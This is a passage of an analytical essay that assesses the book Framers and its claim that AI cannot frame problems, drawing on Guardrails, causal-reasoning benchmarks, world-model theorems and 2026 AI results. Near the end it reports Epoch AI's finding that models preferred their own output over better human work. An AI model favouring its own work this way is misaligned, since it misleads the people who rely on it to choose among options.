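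But they trained a new network from scratch for each version. They never tried a network trained on ordinary chess under the new rules, and they deliberately left out changes to the board, so the study does not test Cukier's example directly. It fits Mayer-Schönberger's remark that AI has to keep starting over when the situation changes, but not his figure of a thousand years, since by the researchers' account a day of self-play could stand in for decades of human play.

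Soemers, Mella and colleagues (2021), in *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants*, studied a case closer to the missing squares. They took networks that had learned one board game and moved them to another, sometimes with a board of a different size or shape. In several cases the network played the new game successfully with no further training. A later paper, *AlphaViT* (2024), summarizes their results as showing that such networks transfer well to other board sizes and minor variants but badly to games with very different rules, and that the earlier training sometimes does harm. The researchers had also worked out in advance how the software should match the pieces and moves of one game to those of another.

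So Cukier's prediction was too strong. Game-playing networks could generalise in 2021, though with human help and to tasks close to those they had trained on. A person who knows chess can start playing, perhaps badly, as soon as they hear one sentence about the missing squares, and these studies do not show a machine doing the same.

### Who deserves the credit for halicin?

*Framers* opens with halicin, an antibiotic that a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology identified in early 2020. Drug developers usually look for molecules that resemble existing antibiotics, but bacteria soon become resistant to these as well. The team, which included the computer scientist Regina Barzilay and the bioengineer Jim Collins, ignored resemblance and considered only whether a molecule killed bacteria. They trained a model on more than 2,300 compounds to predict which would stop *E. coli* from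 growing, then applied it to about 6,000 other molecules, one of which stood out. They later searched a database of more than 100 million molecules.

De Véricourt credits human framing for what newspapers reported as a triumph of AI, both in the interview and in his 2021 article for ESMT Berlin, *To win with AI, focus on our humanity*. People defined the problem and chose which molecules the AI trained on and searched. He makes a similar point about the OpenAI system that beat the best players of the video game *Dota 2* in 2019. Its programmers had to define by hand what counted as a reward.

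He is right about what people contributed, but the model picked out halicin, which his own article describes as an antibiotic "that no human had imagined". The case shows that people did the framing in 2020, but not that a machine could never do it.

Halicin, the opening example in *Framers*, is also an odd choice for a book about causal thinking, because it is one of the best arguments for the earlier book, *Big Data*. *Framers* describes Barzilay's change of frame as a move away from the mechanism by which a molecule worked and towards whether it worked at all. In the language of *Big Data*, she asked what instead of why. The model found patterns that went along with killing bacteria, and the scientists investigated the reason afterwards, which is the order *Big Data* had recommended. Halicin turned out to stop bacteria from storing energy, which no known antibiotic did. It took human judgement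 to see that the method suited the problem, and *Framers* adds something on that point.

### From a weakness to a strength

*Big Data* argued for trusting the data more because people readily see causes everywhere. The table of contents of *Framers* summarizes its chapter on causality as "we are causal inference engines and often wrong, but this is good".

The first chapter gives the example of people who believe a special dance brings rain. Framers argues that people need the scientific method to avoid such mistakes, but that the habit of looking for causes also helps them bring the world partly under their control. Cukier defended the habit similarly in the podcast. De Véricourt did not work on Big Data, so only Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier reversed their view.

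In a talk at Harvard, recorded in the Berkman Klein Center's *Framing Decisions* (2021), Mayer-Schönberger said that *Framers* puts the behavioural economists' criticism of human judgement "on its head". A mental model may restrict people, he argued, but it can free them if they use it well. He did not mention that he had relied on the same criticism himself.

A good argument for the new judgement is that even a false belief about causes tells people what to try, and trying it can expose the mistake. Villagers who skip the dance one year may find that it rains anyway. But people must be free to test the belief, and in a Soviet example from *Framers* they were not. In the 1930s Trofim Lysenko taught farmers that they could plant crops close together because members of the same class do not compete. Scientists who objected lost their jobs, freedom or lives. Yields fell, and the policy contributed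 to famines that killed millions.

Framers treats Lysenko's error as a frame from economics misapplied to farming, because it holds that almost no frame is bad in itself. The error was also a false belief about causes, with nothing good about it. The only frame the book rejects outright is one that denies other frames the right to exist. The ban on other views kept Lysenko's error alive, so being often wrong about causes is good only where other people can point out the mistakes.

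### What reviewers made of it

*Kirkus Reviews* called the book an "astute analysis of problem-solving" and repeated its claim about computers without questioning it. Morgan also accepted the claim. He read the book as reassurance that big data is merely an aid, coming partly from Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier, who had also written *Big Data*. He found the book's call for real disagreement refreshing. Chace liked the idea that frames are tools which people can improve or replace.

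Chace also had two objections. One was that he could not always tell which part of the theory an example was supposed to illustrate. When Jeff Bezos ran Amazon without making a profit, for example, he could have been adapting an old frame or choosing a new one. The distinction matters because the advice to reframe rarely is hard to follow if people cannot tell when they are reframing. In the Everest case, Mayer-Schönberger's test was whether the climbers were still mountaineers. The same test does not settle the Bezos case, because he was still a retailer but had stopped putting profit first, which most retailers would consider the point of the business.

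Chace also objected to the book's portrayal of "hyper-rationalists", people who want machines to make decisions and whom Cukier associated with Silicon Valley. He called them an Aunt Sally, a target set up to be knocked down, and said that optimists about technology want AI to free people's time for creating and imagining. The first chapter describes a more moderate group, who expect people to stay in charge while machines take over everyday judgements, but it names nobody who holds either view. Chace also called the book's treatment of AI's potential a fashionable dismissal. That criticism is less fair to Cukier, who told the Institute for New Economic Thinking that he and his co-authors took AI's benefits as given.

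At the Harvard event, Sabelo Mhlambi, a fellow of the Berkman Klein Center who admired the book, asked what happens when powerful interests stop a society from choosing the right frame. Mayer-Schönberger replied that societies have to create the conditions in which people can use their own frames, and that those who want change must be persuasive and persistent. He had said earlier that rights alone do not achieve this, because an individual with a right to data protection still cannot take on Google. Malavika Jayaram, who directs the Digital Asia Hub, said that technology that works well in the laboratory meets constraints in Asia that people in Silicon Valley do not imagine. If she is right, the options that look realistic depend partly on who sets the limits, and the book's advice to change little and stay with what people can control will suit some people better than others.

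## What the argument implies for decisions made with AI, 2022 to 2026

At the end of the Berkman Klein Center event in May 2021, the host, Urs Gasser, asked how the theory of frames applied to AI. Mayer-Schönberger replied that people are good with mental models but poor at calculating with huge amounts of data, so they should choose the frame and use technology to see what would follow from it.

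His example was a surgeon in Boston who rehearses brain operations on a computer model and a physical one. The surgeon asks "what if I do this?", looks at the result and tries something else, without any risk to the patient. The surgeon supplies the options and decides which outcome is acceptable, and the computer works out the consequences. It can do so only because people have put into the model some knowledge of how a brain responds, much as they supplied the physics for the simulation of an Earth without people.

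*The Power of Mental Modeling and the Limits of AI*, an Exponential View podcast episode with Cukier and Mayer-Schönberger, describes a similar order, in which people first question how they have framed a problem and then use AI to help carry out their solution.

### Sorting job candidates

In 2022, Haufe New Management asked Mayer-Schönberger whether machines make better recruiters. He said that AI is better than people at sorting candidates into known categories, but that it is of little help to a company whose jobs change quickly and that expects employees to keep taking on new roles.

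De Véricourt gave two reasons in the same interview. Hiring often means predicting how somebody will perform over several years, sometimes in a job that did not exist before, so no company has fully representative records to train a machine on. Staff are also entitled to ask why a colleague was promoted instead of them, and he said machines give no rationale. The second reason is weaker now because anyone can ask a chatbot to explain its answer and get reasons at once, although they may not be what produced the answer.

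The first reason still holds, but it applies to people too. A manager who hires for a job nobody has done before has no records either. Mayer-Schönberger answers that the manager can imagine the job and reason about what it would require. That is an advantage only if the manager's picture of the job is roughly right, and Mayer-Schönberger gave an example of experts whose picture was wrong. He said Daimler and BMW thought of a car as a vehicle with a combustion engine, whereas Tesla thought of it as something that needs a motor and a source of power. The German firms had imagination and plenty of engineers, but they kept using the old frame because it had made them successful.

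Mayer-Schönberger warns that AI predicts by extrapolating from the past, which works well while the future resembles the past but fails when the two differ fundamentally. Google Flu Trends failed this way a decade earlier, after people's search habits changed.

At Harvard, he also warned that a tool can impose its own mental model on the people who use it. A smartphone camera alters each picture to match what its makers believe people like. They are often right, but a photographer may have wanted the empty space or the flaw. He called technology enabling when it lets people try out a frame, and "terribly limiting" when it imposes one.

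Hiring software can run into both problems. Its categories make sorting easy, but they are also a frame, taken from the jobs a company used to have. A recruiter who sees only the scores may not notice that a candidate would suit a job the company has not thought of yet.

### How Guardrails changed the argument

Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger published *Guardrails* in 2024. They use the word "guardrails" for the ways society influences individual decisions, from laws and customs to food labels and warning systems. They think most guidance should work like a rail at the edge of a road, which shows drivers where the edge is but doesn't stop a determined person from climbing over it.

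They open with the collision of a Russian airliner and a freighter over southern Germany in July 2002. An air traffic controller told the airliner's crew to descend, while the plane's automatic warning system told them to climb. The freighter's system had told its crew to descend. The Russian captain followed the controller, and everyone on both planes died. Today pilots must obey the warning system even when a controller contradicts it.

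Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger reject following a machine's instructions as a general strategy. They say that what matters about a guardrail, whether technical or social, is which kinds of decision it makes possible. They propose that guardrails should help individuals decide well, come out of debate within a society, and encourage learning.

In a call that Boye summarized, Mayer-Schönberger said he wanted people to always be able to decide against the guidance, and he objected to a chip that would stop a car from exceeding the speed limit. He worried that people who work with AI would stop questioning it and just press the button. He said a Korean airliner had crashed because its pilots had unlearned how to land by hand.

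The collision is awkward for this principle. The two warning systems coordinate which plane climbs and which descends, so they work only if both crews obey, and a captain who uses his freedom to disobey endangers people in the other plane. There is a good case for a strict rule when safety depends on coordination and nobody has time to think. Mayer-Schönberger's preference suits slower decisions better, such as hiring, where a recruiter has time to reconsider a rejected application.

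The book's main argument about AI appears in an extract that Skeptic published in May 2024. Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger begin by explaining that a machine-learning system can adapt if it keeps receiving new data, whereas fixed rules go out of date. Waymo's driverless cars learned from records of how human drivers behaved in many situations and how each choice turned out. Because Waymo went on collecting data, its system could also pick up changes in traffic laws and driving habits.

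This depends on drivers making different choices. If everybody begins to follow the machine's advice, the new data will mostly record its earlier recommendations. The machine will then have little evidence about other choices and will keep making the same recommendations. Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger expect the result to be a "decisional monoculture", as rigid as the fixed rules it replaced.

If a company trains software on its past employees and then hires only the applicants the software ranks highly, it will never find out how the others would have done. After a few years, its records may appear to confirm the ranking, even if the software has been screening out good candidates from the start.

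Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger add that a machine comparing the first steam engines with horses would have rejected the engines, which wasted most of their fuel. People kept working on them because they imagined something better, even without data to support the idea. The two authors admit that most such tinkerers fail.

Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger go too far when they write that machine learning "does not experiment". AlphaZero learned chess by trying moves against itself, and websites routinely show some visitors an option other than the current favourite to learn how they respond. Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger anticipate part of this objection, replying that people often would not accept deliberately worse decisions for the sake of learning, and that trying options at random would take far too long. Their reply is strong in medicine or hiring, where somebody suffers from a bad choice, but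 weaker where a machine can practise in a simulation.

*Guardrails* keeps the claim that machines cannot frame, but relies on it less than *Framers* did. The extract still contrasts people, who use mental models to choose which experiments are worth trying, with machines, which have none and must search at random. But it adds that if a machine did use a mental model, its data would have the limits of that one model. It describes many people with different models as "simply very hard to beat". This is a better argument than the one from 2021, because it would still hold if machines learned to frame. If millions of people took advice from the same few systems, they might all get good advice and still stop trying different things.

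### What Mayer-Schönberger wrote in 2025 and 2026

Mayer-Schönberger (2025) returned to data in an essay for the International Monetary Fund's magazine. He wrote that Google built its spellchecker from billions of users' typing errors, and that no competitor had anything similar. He wants laws that require companies to share data, especially non-personal data, so that many firms can try their ideas on it and the reward goes to "ideation, not data hoarding". This fits the division of labour, since the data become useful when somebody has an idea about them, although he did not say that the idea has to come from a person.

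In The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026), Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser wrote that AI is shaping all kinds of human decisions and that nobody knows the long-term effect. They compared lawmakers with the officials who worried that passengers on early steam trains would run out of oxygen above 20 miles an hour, but neglected the greater danger of exploding boilers. They advised regulating now, on the assumption that some rules will turn out to be wrong, and building institutions that can notice and correct the mistakes. They neither repeated nor withdrew the claim that machines cannot frame.

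### Cukier's reply on language models

*Framers* came out before most people had used a language model. Brenner later asked Cukier whether people still had an advantage in causality, counterfactuals and constraints. "Absolutely," said Cukier, who thought the advantage was clearer than ever. He took language models' hallucinations, the falsehoods they state with confidence, as a sign that they have no inherent sense of causation and produce counterfactuals without constraints.

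Mayer-Schönberger also acknowledged that language models "work fabulously", and attributed this to people. The text they learn from embodies human mental models, including causes, counterfactuals and constraints. People then score the answers so that the system gives fewer bad ones, which he called "the very essence" of constraints.

His evidence from hallucination is weak. Cukier and his co-authors excused people's false beliefs about causes, so he cannot treat a similar error in a language model as proof that it has no grasp of causes. He would need to show that the model's errors differ in kind from people's.

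If a language model's answer is good because the training text contained a human frame, as Cukier argued, then the model has in some way applied that frame to the question. He did not acknowledge this concession. People also get most of their frames from others. A medical student who learns from a textbook that germs cause infection, and then washes her hands before treating a wound the book never mentioned, is using a frame she did not invent. Cukier could reply that a language model only repeats what people have written about similar cases. Researchers can test this by asking it questions whose answers nobody has written down.

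### Tests of causal and counterfactual reasoning

Hanna Dettki, Brenden Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us? Even Better?*, gave people and four language models the same problems. Each problem described two possible causes of one effect and asked how likely one of the three was, given information about the others. For example, rain is a likely cause of a wet lawn, but it becomes less likely once someone learns that the sprinkler was on. GPT-3.5, the oldest model, often gave answers that made no sense. GPT-4o and Claude often came closer than people did to the answers probability theory requires.

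Models did worse on other tests. Yuefei Chen and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,000 counterfactual questions for *CounterBench*, using made-up names for the causes and effects so that a model could not rely on what it had read about real ones. Most of the models they tested did about as well as random guessing. The models did better when the researchers had them work through the problem in steps and go back when a step failed.

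Aniket Vashishtha and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which part of the task is hard. Their *Executable Counterfactuals* uses short computer programs, so answers can be checked by running the code. A program might add a hidden number to whatever the user types in. Told that 3 returned 10, a solver is asked what 5 would have returned. The solver must infer that the hidden number is 7, change the input to 5, and calculate 12. If the question states the hidden number, only the last two steps remain, and it becomes a question about an intervention. Leading models of the time, including OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, were 25 to 40 percent less accurate when they also had to infer the hidden part.

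So these models were weakest at reasoning back from what happened to the circumstances behind it, as people must when they ask whether a particular building would have burned anyway. But when Vashishtha and colleagues trained smaller models by rewarding correct answers on such programs, accuracy on new kinds of program rose to 1.5 to 2 times its earlier level, and the models also improved on mathematical word problems. The companies have since released much stronger models, so the 2025 scores are a poor guide to what AI could do by the end of 2026.

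All three studies contradict the strongest version of the 2021 claim, that AI has no understanding of causes, if understanding means answering questions about unfamiliar causes correctly. They are much less relevant to the division of labour, because in each test the researchers described the causes and asked the question, so the model had to use a frame they had chosen.

### When a capable agent must have a model of its world

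Tests can show only how a system answers the questions in them. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt (2024) used mathematics to ask what any decision-maker, human or machine, must have learned if it still chooses well after somebody changes its surroundings.

The idea behind the proof is that an agent's choices reveal its beliefs. Suppose an agent earns a point for correctly betting on whether it will rain. An experimenter tells it that she will seed the clouds with probability *q* and otherwise make sure the day is dry. If seeding brings rain with probability *p*, the chance of rain is *q* times *p*, and a perfect agent bets on rain when this is more than one half. The experimenter raises *q* gradually, and the agent switches to betting on rain when *q* passes 0.625. She can then calculate, without asking the agent about seeding, that *p* is 0.5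 divided by 0.625, or 0.8.

Richens and Everitt proved that if an agent does almost as well as possible across a large enough set of such changes, an observer can recover an approximate causal model of everything relevant to its payoff. For a perfect agent, the model is exact. They assumed that the agent knows what has changed, that the changes affect which choice is best, and that the agent's decision does not alter the conditions that determine its payoff, as when someone bets on the weather. The set must also include interventions on each relevant part of the environment and mixtures of those interventions.

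New York's brickwork permits illustrate the result. If the city had paid for new brickwork everywhere, a system would have to use the fact that permits had only been a sign of careful owners to keep ranking buildings accurately.

A second theorem covers decisions that do affect the world. In *General Agents Contain World Models*, Richens, David Abel and colleagues (2025) considered agents that pursue goals over many steps. Suppose an agent must choose between two goals: having an action succeed more than *r* times in 100 attempts, or having it succeed *r* times or fewer. If the agent changes its choice when *r* is about 30, it evidently predicts a success rate of about 30 percent. By repeating this for every action and situation, an observer can reconstruct the agent's world model, meaning its predictions of what its actions will lead to. This model must become more accurate as the agent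 succeeds more reliably and at longer goals, but an agent that looks only one step ahead need not have one.

This proof assumes that the agent sees the complete state of its environment, that the number of states is finite, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the rules never change. The resulting model is also more limited than a causal one, because it predicts the results of the agent's actions without necessarily showing how the parts of the environment affect one another.

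The theorems support Mayer-Schönberger, Cukier and de Véricourt on one important point, that a decision-maker with no causal knowledge will fail after some changes, however much data it has. This is close to Mayer-Schönberger's warning about futures that differ from the past. But the theorems apply equally to people and machines, so they give no reason to think a machine cannot acquire causal knowledge. They also do not establish that any particular language model has it, because nobody has shown that one chooses well across all the changes or goals the proofs require. And a causal model of the kind in the first theorem is not always enough to determine what would have happened in a particular past case.

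### Famous problems and ordinary research

Results in mathematics have since severely tested Mayer-Schönberger's remark that a machine might find a good solution 1,000 years too late. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, published by djbinder on the forum LessWrong in December 2026, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most discussed, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of results by AI. That was more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four.

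A proof can begin in countless ways, almost all of which lead nowhere, so a system that "just samples" could not have done this. The analysis by djbinder also did not support the idea that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, single cases that disprove a conjecture. Among the 300 most discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade. So Mayer-Schönberger was wrong, at least in mathematics, that machines cannot reduce countless options to the essential ones.

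The result is less relevant to the rest of the 2021 claim. Mathematical proofs do not depend on physical causes, and a computer can often check whether a proof is correct. Mathematicians had also posed these problems and made them famous, so people had already decided they were worth solving.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), staff at the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from their own jobs and graded the results by hand against the standard they expect of employees. No model met that standard on any task, but two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are about equal on Epoch's index of benchmarks. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out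 the most important findings.

These weaknesses are close to what *Framers* predicted. Someone who stays with a first attempt has not imagined the alternatives, and someone who cannot tell which finding matters lacks a good frame for the question. The weaknesses also resemble the conservatism that Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger feared. But falling short of a professional standard does not show that machines cannot frame, and Epoch's tasks came from a single organization.

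Epoch also found that the models preferred their own output to better work by people. This matters for anyone trying to follow Mayer-Schönberger's division of labour. If a manager writes three options, asks a model for a fourth and then has the same model choose among all four, the model may well choose its own, even when one of the manager's is better.
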